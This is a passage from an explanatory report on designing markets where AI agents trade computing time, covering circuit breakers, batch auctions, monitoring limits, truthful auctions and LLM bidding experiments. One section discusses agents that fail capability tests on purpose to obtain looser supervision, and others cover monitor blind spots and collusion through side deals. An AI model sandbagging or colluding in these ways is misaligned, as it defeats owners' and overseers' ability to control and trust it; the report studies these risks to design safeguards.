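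So hundreds of pauses, each sensible by itself, made it harder to price everything that depended on the paused shares. The exchanges later changed how they set the first reference price of the day and how trading restarts after a pause. An agent market could have the same problem if some agents sell services built from other agents' services.

The market-wide halts were hardly used until 2020. They had stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. Then, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March, which Optiver's *5 things you should know about* lists:

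| Day in March 2020 | Trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, but on three of the four days it closed down more than 7%. According to Markets Media, the research arm of the World Federation of Exchanges concluded that the halts helped relieve the pressure. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. They disagree about what would have happened without the halts, and four days with no comparison can't settle that.

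China's experience was clearly worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day, the market fell 5%, paused, and hit the 7% limit less than ten minutes after reopening. On 7 January it hit the 7% limit about two minutes after reopening, and trading ended for the day within half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule, which had been in force for four days.

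*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied those two days and found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. But the rule can't explain the whole decline, because the market fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when there was no circuit breaker.

South Korea's circuit breaker stops trading much more often than the US market-wide rule, which has done so on five days since 1988. On 6 November 2026, the South Korean breaker halted trading for 20 minutes at 9:03 a.m., after the country's main share index fell by more than 8%. It was the tenth halt that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

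### How a known threshold can speed up selling

The two minutes on 7 January 2016 suggest that a known threshold for closing the market can hasten selling. Traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do so at once.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose computing time starts the day at $10 an hour, and the platform will close for the day if the price falls by 7%, to $9.30. The price is now $9.50. A seller thinks there is a 10% chance of a closure, after which it would get only $7.50 an hour, because some of its hours would expire unsold. Waiting is then worth

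0.9 × $9.50 + 0.1 × $7.50 = $9.30.

The seller should accept any offer above $9.30. If most sellers reason the same way, the price can drop to the threshold and trigger the closure they were worried about. As the price gets closer to $9.30, a closure becomes more likely, so sellers accept even less.

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for a circuit breaker's tendency to pull the price toward the threshold that triggers a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect by comparing a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model trade continuously and know the rule. They can't adjust their holdings during a halt, even if news arrives, so they want to hold less when a halt is near. The price then has to fall until someone is willing to buy what they want to sell. The investors are responding sensibly to the rule,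 not panicking. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) had already shown that the circuit breaker itself makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

To test this, the team used trades in S&P 500 futures to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment between 2013 and 2020. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume went up. These results fit the model, but they are harder to interpret because a market gets close to the threshold only after a large fall, and large falls tend to bring volatility and heavy trading whether or not there is a circuit breaker.

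There is also a theoretical case for halts. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market crashes to bank runs, since people sell mainly because they expect others to sell. A halt could stop such a run, although the paper calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". Chen and colleagues find that a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mostly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

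According to Vereckey, Chen advises designers to set the threshold in proportion to how much prices normally move. As a rough illustration, suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% fall almost never happens, but with a standard deviation of 2.5%, it happens on about one day in 44, or five or six times a year. Real prices have more extreme days than this, so such falls are more common in practice. The price of computing time might easily move by 10% on an ordinary day, and a platform that copied the stock market's 7% threshold would keep halting for no good reason.

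Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price alone. In the computing-time market, a large fall in price may only mean that a new data centre has opened. Direct signs of trouble might include a sudden lack of buyers, a wide gap between buying and selling prices, or many agents sending the same order within a second.

### Trading elsewhere during a pause

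A pause binds only the venues that apply it. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges kept trading, so some sell orders went to venues with few buyers. This is one reason the current price bands cover every US venue. Central data processors publish the bands, and each venue must have procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside them. However, the bands for shares do not apply to options on those shares.

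The operator of the computing-time market has less control over where agents trade. If it pauses trading, agents can move to a competing platform or arrange sales in private messages. The pause may then shift the selling to somewhere with fewer buyers and no limits. The price there can fall further and lower the price on the first platform when it reopens.

Where operators accept the same rules, platforms can reduce this problem by agreeing on common thresholds and sharing a signal that pauses them all. On the open internet, nobody can impose a pause on everyone, so a platform has to assume its agents can trade elsewhere. It can still guarantee that no trades take place on the platform itself during a pause.

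### Handling orders in batches

Circuit breakers react to unusual events, but a market can also run more slowly all the time by collecting orders for a short interval and then matching them all at once. Exchanges already do this when they open and close for the day. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed doing it throughout the day, for example every tenth of a second.

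Their argument starts from a flaw in continuous trading, where the first order to arrive wins. Suppose a seller offers hours at $10, and public news makes them worth $12. The seller tries to cancel the offer while nine other agents try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the seller has a one-in-ten chance of being first, so it usually loses $2 an hour. Sellers protect themselves by raising prices or offering fewer hours, and everyone has a reason to pay for faster connections.

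Budish and colleagues looked for this effect in two products that track the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices briefly diverged, a fast trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. The large sums traders had spent on speed mainly changed which of them made the profit.

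In a batch auction, the seller's cancellation and the nine buying orders usually arrive in the same interval, and the cancellation takes effect before any orders are matched. If the seller is too slow to cancel, the nine buyers still have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $12. Being slightly faster helps only when the news arrives so close to the end of the interval that the fast agent's order gets in and the slow one's doesn't. With a 1-millisecond advantage and a 100-millisecond interval, this happens about 1% of the time.

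Language-model agents may take seconds to respond, so they would need longer intervals. If one agent needs one second to react and another needs ten, an interval of a minute gives the faster agent an advantage about 15% of the time. An interval of five minutes reduces this to 3%, but everybody waits longer for a trade. The wait probably wouldn't matter to firms that buy computing time for the next day, but it might be a problem for an agent in the middle of a task.

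The matching programs that Garg and colleagues proved correct are suitable for such a market with one change. They rank orders at the same price by arrival time, which would again reward speed. The operator can instead use a distinct random number as the timestamp for each order in a batch. The theorems still apply because they hold for any set of distinct timestamps. One can then also prove from the platform's code that the order in which messages arrive within a batch doesn't affect anyone's chances.

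Batching limits the price to one change per interval and gives buyers who need a few seconds to respond a chance to take part before that change. It doesn't prevent a crash, because if 200 agents all submit sell orders in the same interval, the price will be very low or there will be no buyers. The method is practical for a large market, since Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds for many years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020.

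### Circuit breakers for AI agents

A platform for agents could measure more than prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers such as a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of some resource, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The platform would respond in tiers. It might first raise transaction fees or slow down particular agents or parts of the market, and pause all non-essential activity only in serious cases. Activity would resume fully after somebody had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

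The tiers improve on a single halt because a mild first response does little harm if the alarm is false. They may also weaken the magnet effect, since an agent has less reason to hurry if the next step is only a higher fee. The rule for resuming is weaker, because the market would stay restricted until the analysis was finished, and an unusual event among thousands of agents could take days to explain. Stock exchanges instead reopen at a set time. A deadline would limit the delay here too, but the market might then reopen too early.

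Tomašev and colleagues also want to withhold details of the monitoring from agents so that agents can't exploit those details. A secret threshold would make it harder for agents to rush to sell just before a halt. But agents can estimate the threshold from past halts, and an owner can't check a guarantee about a rule that the operator won't publish. One compromise is to publish what happens during a pause and keep only the exact trigger secret.

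Tomašev and colleagues report no test of these circuit breakers, and the stock-market evidence doesn't establish that agents would behave as investors do. Agents built on the same model might all start selling at the same distance from a threshold, which would strengthen the magnet effect, or they might ignore the threshold. An operator could find out by running a simulated market with the same agents, with and without the circuit breaker, and comparing how they trade as the price approaches the threshold. Chen and colleagues made this comparison in their model, and repeating it with agents would take relatively few resources.

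### When the monitor sees only part of the market

A circuit breaker can respond only to what it measures, and only after measuring it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out some consequences of these limits. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views.

In the model, an agent's risk, such as how much it has borrowed, normally stays near a safe level. If something goes wrong, the risk starts to drift towards a limit. Monitors take noisy measurements at intervals, and the system intervenes once they are confident that something is wrong. It succeeds if it detects the problem and reacts before the risk reaches the limit. The average time to detection is

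*s* × (½ + ln(1/*α*) / *I*),

where *s* is the time between measurements, *α* is the tolerance for false alarms, and *I* is how much information one measurement gives about the problem.

Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent whose borrowing would reach its limit in 20 seconds. With *α* = 0.001 and *I* = 0.2, the monitors need about 35 measurements on average to detect the problem. This takes 3.5 seconds if they measure every tenth of a second, but more than 17 minutes if they measure every 30 seconds. They would have to measure at least every 0.57 seconds to have a reasonable chance of detecting it in time. More accurate measurements would also help, since they increase *I*.

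Monitors can miss some problems no matter how often they take measurements. Suppose every monitor counts the files a coding agent deletes, but none records which files they are. If the agent switches from deleting temporary files to deleting important ones at the same rate, the measurements don't change. Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help, so the operator needs one that measures something else, such as which files were deleted.

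Monitors that share a source of error, such as the same log or the same language model, have a similar weakness. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. Averaging the readings of *N* monitors reduces the variance of the error to a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* of a single monitor's. If *r* is 0.5, five monitors reduce it to 60%, but no number of monitors can reduce it below 50%.

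The model also shows why a platform should record what agents attempt as well as what happens. If the platform refuses an agent's oversized orders, the agent's account looks normal. The refused orders are the best sign that something is wrong, and they still appear in a record of attempts.

Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the whole population of agents, because failures in open environments can appear at the population level. If every agent in the computing-time market places one permitted order at once, monitors that each watch a single account would detect nothing unusual. A monitor would have to add up the orders to detect the surge.

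### Delaying actions that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee's most striking result concerns actions that are instant and irreversible, such as sending a payment. If these occur at random at an average rate *λ*, the probability of at least one during a time *T* is

1 − e^(−*λT*),

regardless of how many monitors there are or how quickly they react. At a rate of one disaster per 1,000 days, the chance over 30 days is about 3%. The only way to lower it is to reduce *λ*, for example by removing the agent's ability to make payments.

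Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their assumption that nothing the monitors trigger can affect the rate of disasters. But a real pause blocks payments while it lasts. If disasters tend to follow warning signs, such as a run of strange orders, a pause triggered by those signs could prevent some of the disasters. The result is right about disasters that come without warning but too pessimistic about those that follow warning signs.

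A designer can also delay an action that would otherwise be instant. Reid and colleagues propose transaction delays, and under Nagaraj and Lee's model, a delay has to be longer than the time needed to detect a problem and react to it. For the trading agent in the example, a ten-second delay would usually be enough if the monitors measured every tenth of a second, but useless if they measured every 30 seconds.

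Delays have an advantage over circuit breakers because they apply to every transaction of a given kind, not only once a threshold is reached. Traders therefore have no reason to rush to trade before a halt. But delays also slow harmless transactions, so they suit large withdrawals better than $50 orders.

Evidence that this works for AI agents is still thin. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about risks and controls but report no experiment. Nagaraj and Lee ran simulations in which the chance of reaching the limit matched their formula to within 0.8%. That confirms the mathematics, but they chose the input values for illustration, and they call estimating those values from real systems the central open problem. To use the detection formula, an operator would first have to measure how quickly trouble develops on its own platform, for instance by staging harmless incidents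 and timing how long the monitors take to detect them.

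## Making honest behaviour the best strategy

Caps and pauses limit harm, but they give an agent no reason to bid what an hour of computing time is worth to the agent's owner. The matching programs that Garg and colleagues proved correct don't either, because they take the stated prices as given. If agents misstate what the hours are worth, the hours can go to firms that need them less. A designer can try to prevent this by choosing payments that make honesty each agent's best strategy.

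### The second-price auction

Suppose the computing-time market auctions one hour on a fast machine. The hour is worth $40 to agent A's owner, $30 to B's and $20 to C's. Each agent sends one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid these amounts, A wins and pays $30, so its owner gains $10.

Economists call this a second-price auction. To prove that bidding one's value is the best strategy, let *v* be any bidder's value and *m* the highest bid from anyone else. If the bidder wins, it pays *m*, so its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

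- If *m* is below *v*, winning earns *v* − *m*, which is better than the zero from losing. A bid of *v* wins.
- If *m* is above *v*, winning would lose money. A bid of *v* loses, which costs nothing.
- If *m* equals *v*, the bidder earns zero whether it wins or loses.

A bid of *v* therefore earns the larger of *v* − *m* and zero, and no other bid can earn more. This is true for every *m*, so the bidder doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

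If B overbids and offers $45, it beats A, pays A's bid of $40 for an hour worth $30, and loses $10. A smaller overbid of $35 would have changed nothing for B, since A would still have won. If instead A underbids and offers $25, the hour goes to B and A misses a gain of $10. If A had bid $35, it would still have won and paid the same $30.

If winners paid their own bids, A would gain nothing by bidding $40. It would try to bid just above B's bid, and if it guessed too low, the hour would go to B, which values it less.

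The proof holds whatever the other bidders do, but the prediction that A gets the hour depends on all three agents choosing their best strategy.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument depends on several assumptions about each bidder:

- **It wants the modelled payoff.** The proof counts only the owner's value minus the price. An agent whose instructions are to keep a competitor from getting computing time may be happy to overbid, and so may one that an attacker controls.
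- **It knows its value.** If nobody knows how reliable the machine is, the winner tends to be the bidder that overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse.
- **It acts once.** If A's bid reveals that its owner would pay $40, the seller can set a minimum price of $39 tomorrow. A might then do better by bidding less today.
- **It uses one name.** When only one hour is for sale, a buyer's second account can only raise the price the buyer pays. With several items for sale, false names can be profitable. A seller can also use a false name to bid the price up.
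- **It makes no side deals.** A could pay B $5 to stay out of the auction. A would then win at C's bid of $20, leaving A and B each $5 better off and the seller $10 worse off.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, states the last assumption in a footnote, which says that after the auction one participant cannot send another money or have a brick thrown through their window by the other. In the computing-time market, agents meet every day and can send each other messages, so the designer has to check these assumptions. The auctioneer must also be honest, since one that invents a bid of $39 can charge A almost its full value.

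### When the best strategy is obvious

Even when truthful bidding is best, participants often fail to see it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which people bid for a virtual prize with a known cash value. In sealed second-price auctions, the price matched the second-highest value at most 20% of the time, and bidders were still making large mistakes after 30 rounds.

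An operator can't fully solve this by announcing that honesty is best, because participants have reason to doubt such announcements. As Li recounts, the US programme that matches medical graduates to hospitals once told applicants they could safely report their true preferences, which was wrong under the method it used at the time. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions.

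The same experiment also tested an ascending clock auction. The price starts low and rises steadily, and each bidder decides at every price whether to stay or leave for good. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. Choosing when to leave amounts to choosing a sealed bid, so the same strategy is best, which here means staying until the price reaches your value. But people quickly learned to follow it in the clock auction, and the price matched the second-highest value 76% of the time.

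Li explains the difference with a stricter requirement. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where another strategy would first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of following it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if behaving truthfully is obviously dominant for every participant.

Agent A's choices show why the clock passes this test. When the price is $25, A can stay until $40 and at worst win nothing and pay nothing, which is the same result as leaving now. When the price is $41, leaving gives A zero, and staying can only lead to zero or a loss. At every price, A can see what to do without thinking about B and C.

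The sealed-bid auction fails this test because the worst outcome of bidding $40 is a gain of zero, if somebody else bids more, while the best outcome of bidding $50 is a gain of nearly $40, if everyone else bids almost nothing. Truthful bidding is still best, but A can see this only by comparing the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

Li also proves that, in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can misreport together so that every member is better off. In the clock auction, B can help A by leaving early, but B gains nothing unless A pays it. Collusion therefore depends on side payments. The operator can look for these in its own ledger, but firms can also pay each other elsewhere.

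A clock auction works for sellers too. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcast rights from television stations by offering each one a series of falling prices. Most stations couldn't check the complicated algorithm that set the prices, but they could see that they should quit once the price fell below what staying on the air was worth to them.

Li proves that some strategy-proof mechanisms have no obvious version, including a standard method of swapping goods among three or more participants. Researchers also disagree about why clocks help. In an experiment described in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the result. Obvious strategy-proofness predicts no benefit from this, because they still had to choose the bid in advance. Yet adding the clock removed about half of the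 difference in errors between sealed bids and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave.

### Whether AI agents bid truthfully

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared the two formats using agents from four model families. Three agents bid in each auction, with values drawn at random from $0 to $49. The clock rose in steps of 50 cents and didn't show when rivals left. These are the average differences between an agent's bid, or the price at which it left, and its value:

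| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock auction brought every model closer to truthful bidding on average. The averages understate the errors, because overbids and underbids cancel out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sealed bids were about $2 above or below its value.

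All four are older models, which the researchers chose because they still made enough mistakes to study. The models' most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but the models didn't adapt the plan when the rules changed. On average, GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

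Rewriting the instructions also helped. A text that laid out the possible outcomes and explained that an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter statement of the same point reduced it to $1.95. But asking agents to consider what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. The evidence for the two helpful texts is moderate, since neither result passes the usual 5% significance threshold after correcting for all twenty texts in the study.

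The agents' explanations were a poor guide to these improvements. The bids got better after the shorter statement, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. An operator should therefore test what agents bid rather than whether they can explain the auction.

An appendix covers four stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard instructions, their sealed bids differed from their values by an average of three cents. But one rewording, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12 cents to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models' errors did not change.

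In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out the best strategy for the wrong kind of auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of the value. Agent A would bid $26.67 and lose to a truthful B. If all three agents made the same mistake, A would still win, but it would pay only $20 instead of $30. The hour would go to the right firm, so an operator who checked only the winner would not notice the mistake.

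*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found a similar pattern with two small Llama models in a second-price auction. The bidder with the highest value won in all 30 runs with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its value of $90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's matched its value only once, and its bids ranged from $75 to $100. These errors didn't change the winner, probably because the values were far apart; in the study's example, the next-highest value is $65.

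In a first run, Llama 4 Scout appeared less truthful than it was because the software read the first number in the model's reply as the bid. A platform handling real money could make the same error, so it should have agents enter bids in a separate field.

Experiments with people don't reliably predict how agents will err. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people tend to bid above their value in second-price auctions, whereas most of the models that deviated bid below it. Underbidding costs the seller money, because the second-highest bid sets the price. But formats that are harder for people were generally also harder for the three large models without extended reasoning. GPT-5 mini made almost no errors in any private-value format with usable data.

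Shah and colleagues also found that the closing rule affected when agents bid in a simulated marketplace similar to eBay. When auctions had a fixed end, agents placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last scheduled period, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. A fixed end gives fast agents an advantage, as continuous trading does.

Recent models can bid truthfully in a simple auction, but an operator can't assume they will with its own wording of the instructions. It also can't measure their truthfulness in the live market, because it doesn't know how much each owner values what is for sale. It has to run test auctions in which it assigns those values, as these researchers did, and repeat them when it changes the instructions or when agents switch to new models.

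### Agents that hide what they can do

An agent can claim any value for an hour of computing time, but it can't overstate its ability on a test, because it can fail on purpose but can't pass a test that is beyond it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on this asymmetry. In its model, the designer knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do. The agent first makes a report, which may consist of its test results, and then receives instructions and acts.

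The designer has to make it worthwhile for the agent to report honestly and follow its instructions. These two incentives have to be checked together, because an agent might pretend to be weak to get loose supervision and then use its hidden ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can consider only mechanisms in which being both honest and obedient is the agent's best choice, because these can produce any equilibrium outcome that other mechanisms can.

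One of their examples, about limits on what an agent may do, can be restated as a spending cap. Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. The agent knows this amount but its owner doesn't, and the owner's loss is the square of the error. A careful agent wants to spend $5 more than the right amount, and a greedy one $20 more.

If the owner knew which agent it had, it would cap the greedy one at $30. That agent hits the cap whenever the right amount for a job is above $10, and the right amounts for those jobs average $30. By the same reasoning, the owner would cap the careful agent at $45.

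Now suppose there is a weak agent that can handle orders only up to $40 and a strong one that can handle any order up to $50. The owner can test for this ability. Whether the test helps depends on which agent is greedy:

- **The strong agent is careful and the weak one is greedy.** The owner offers a cap of $45 to an agent that passes and $30 to one that fails. The strong agent has no reason to fail, and the weak one can't pass. The owner does as well as if it had known everything.
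- **The strong agent is greedy and the weak one is careful.** The owner would like to cap the strong agent at $30 and let the weak one spend up to its maximum of $40. But the strong agent would then fail on purpose to get the higher cap. The owner can do no better than to give both the same cap, which is about $35 if the two are equally likely, so the test is useless.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the same result for a continuous range of abilities. Testing gives the designer everything that full knowledge would if bias falls as ability rises, but it is no better than a single cap for everyone if bias rises with ability. When the relationship is mixed, the best policy sets a single cap within some ranges of ability and varies it within others. In every case, the cap must not get looser as the test score falls.

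That last rule is useful even to an operator who knows little about its agents, but setting the optimal caps requires knowing how bias varies with ability, which is usually the hardest thing to find out. The examples are deliberately simple, and the paper reports no experiments with real agents.

The paper also considers several agents at once. In one example, the mechanism rewards agents for accurate reports about each other, which in theory can produce any outcome if their beliefs about one another are distinct enough. This result requires rewards that can be as large as necessary and cost nothing. That may be reasonable when a developer is training a model, but in the computing-time market someone would have to pay for the rewards.

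### What no truthful mechanism can achieve

The second-price auction works partly because its task is simple. Economists have proved that honesty, efficiency and other desirable properties often cannot all hold at once.

**Voting without payments.** Suppose the 200 firms vote on which of three standard contracts to use, and the one with the most votes wins. Ninety firms prefer X, 80 prefer Y, and 30 prefer Z, with Y as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, X wins. If the 30 firms vote for Y instead, Y wins by 110 to 90, so those 30 firms gain by misreporting their preference.

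The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. It shows that the only voting rules under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences are those that always pick one particular voter's favourite.

The theorem doesn't apply to auctions because bidders all prefer to pay less, so their preferences can't take every possible form. It doesn't always apply to votes on a number either. Suppose five firms want maximum order sizes of $20, $30, $50, $60 and $90, and each prefers a limit closer to its own choice. If the platform adopts the middle answer, $50, no firm gains by lying. If the firm that wants $90 says $500, the result stays the same, and if it names a figure below $50, the limit moves further from $90.

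Suppose an hour is worth $40 to a buyer and costs a seller $30 to provide. If they trade at the midpoint of their stated prices, the price is $35 if both are honest. But the buyer can say $32 and get the hour for $31. If the seller's cost had been $33, that lie would have prevented a trade that made the two $7 better off in total.

The platform could make honesty the best strategy for both buyer and seller by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost of $30 and paying the seller the buyer's stated value of $40. Neither can then get a better price by lying, but the platform loses $10 on the trade.

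Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this conflict is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private, independent and spread over overlapping ranges, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen without outside money or forced participation. This is true even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average when the other side is honest. When both amounts are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, the best possible mechanism allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $10, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains.

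In a larger market, the platform can reduce the loss by giving up only the least valuable trade, an approach that McAfee published in 1992. Suppose two buyers value an hour at $40 and $30, and two sellers have costs of $10 and $20. The platform drops the trade between the $30 buyer and the $20 seller and uses their figures to set prices for the remaining pair. The $40 buyer pays $30, the $10 seller receives $20, and the platform keeps the $10 difference. Everyone does best by being honest, but the dropped trade would have been worth $10. If 100 trades were possible, the platform would still have to give up only one.

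**Bidding under false names.** The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items by charging each winner the amount by which its presence reduces what the others get. It is strategy-proof if every bidder uses only one name.

Suppose two machines are for sale. The pair is worth $40 to firm A and $30 to firm B, but one machine alone is worth nothing to A. If both firms are honest, A wins and pays $30.

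Now B opens two accounts, and each bids $30 for a different machine, so together they beat A with $60. If the first account hadn't bid, A would have won both machines, and the total value to the other bidders would have been $40. The first account's bid reduces that to the second account's $30, so the first account pays the $10 difference. The second account pays $10 for the same reason. B gets the pair for $20 and makes a profit of $10, while A, which valued the machines more, gets nothing.

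In 2004, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that when bidders can want combinations of items, no mechanism can in general be both efficient and safe against bids made under false names. An operator can either verify who owns each account, with the difficulties that Douceur identified, or accept some inefficiency. For example, if each machine has a fixed price, an extra account can't lower what its owner pays.

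### Contracts and mediators

Outside auctions, two agents may both do better if they cooperate, even though each does better still by cheating. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing, so each agent earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways to change this. A contract can require any agent that cheats to pay the other agent 2. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner then earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a cheater earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would earn by cheating too. Cooperating is therefore best whether or not the other agent cheats.

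A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It announces that if both agents let it decide for them, it will cooperate on behalf of both, and if only one does, it will cheat on that agent's behalf. If one agent lets the mediator decide, the other earns 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by refusing.

The other two approaches rely on memory. Under repetition, the same agents play many rounds and can respond to past cheating. Under reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record.

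The experiment used six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games of this kind. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 means the result when everyone cheats and 1 the result when everyone cooperates. The second column gives the result after a simulated process in which more successful models became more common:

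| Rules | Average across all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best in the mixed population. Repetition worked equally well once the less capable models had become rare. Reputation did much worse, which matters in a market of 200 agents, where agents often deal with strangers. Agents cooperated less when they could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners.

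Theory alone would not have predicted these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts and mediators, and also under repetition and the fuller form of reputation if the chance of further rounds is high enough. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If all agents expect the others to cheat and reject every contract, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

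The good result for contracts in *CoopEval* seems to conflict with the result of Ng and Shen's simulated market, where agents with enforceable contracts earned less than agents who could only talk. This is probably because contracts in that market were slow to negotiate, whereas in *CoopEval* each agent proposed one contract, the group voted, and the software enforced the winning contract at no cost. A platform that offers standard contracts ready to sign would probably get closer to the *CoopEval* result. Mediators did well in both experiments.

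The models did not benefit equally from contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally cheated. An agent's owner could therefore lose from a contract system that benefits the market as a whole.

The games were also much simpler than real trade. Every agent knew the exact payoffs, and the software could always identify who had cheated. In the computing-time market, the effectiveness of a contract that penalises a seller for failing to deliver depends on how well the platform can verify delivery.

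Enforceable contracts can also undermine the auction. A and B could sign a contract in which A pays B $5 to stay out, and the platform would then enforce a side deal of the kind that the second-price proof assumes away. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between some agents can come at the expense of others. An operator that offers contracts should therefore limit them to matters such as delivery and quality, and refuse to enforce any promise about bidding.

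## Rules for agents that learn and collude

The proof that honesty is the best strategy in a second-price auction treats each auction by itself. An agent in the computing-time market may bid hundreds of times a week and adjust its bids based on the results, while its rivals do the same. Prices then depend on how the agents learn as well as on the payment rule.

### No-regret learning

In the long run, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as if it had always taken the single action that turned out best. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to an agent's owner, winners pay their own bids, and the highest rival bids in four auctions are $3, $7, $3 and $7. An agent that bids $5 every time wins twice and gains an average of $2.50 per auction. If it had always bid $3.01, it would have gained about $3.50 per auction. The difference of about $1 is its average regret. A no-regret learner's average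 regret shrinks to zero or less as the number of auctions grows, whatever the others bid.

Multiplicative weights is a common algorithm of this kind. It gives every possible bid a weight and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it calculates what each bid would have earned and raises the weights of the bids that would have earned more.

When all participants are no-regret learners, the long-run pattern of their bids approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of joint bids in which nobody could do better on average by switching to one fixed bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example with two bidders, scaled up here to an hour worth $10 to each. The agents always bid the same amount as each other, each of the four amounts below comes up a quarter of the time, and a coin toss decides who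 wins and pays:

| Both agents bid | Average gain for each | Most that an agent could average by always bidding just above this |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| $4.60 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| $6.40 | $1.80 | $2.70 |
| $7.30 | $1.35 | $2.70 |

Each agent gains $2.71 on average over the four rows, and no fixed bid would average more than $2.70, so neither has any regret. Yet the seller receives only $4.58 on average. In a single auction, the two would have bid each other up to almost $10.

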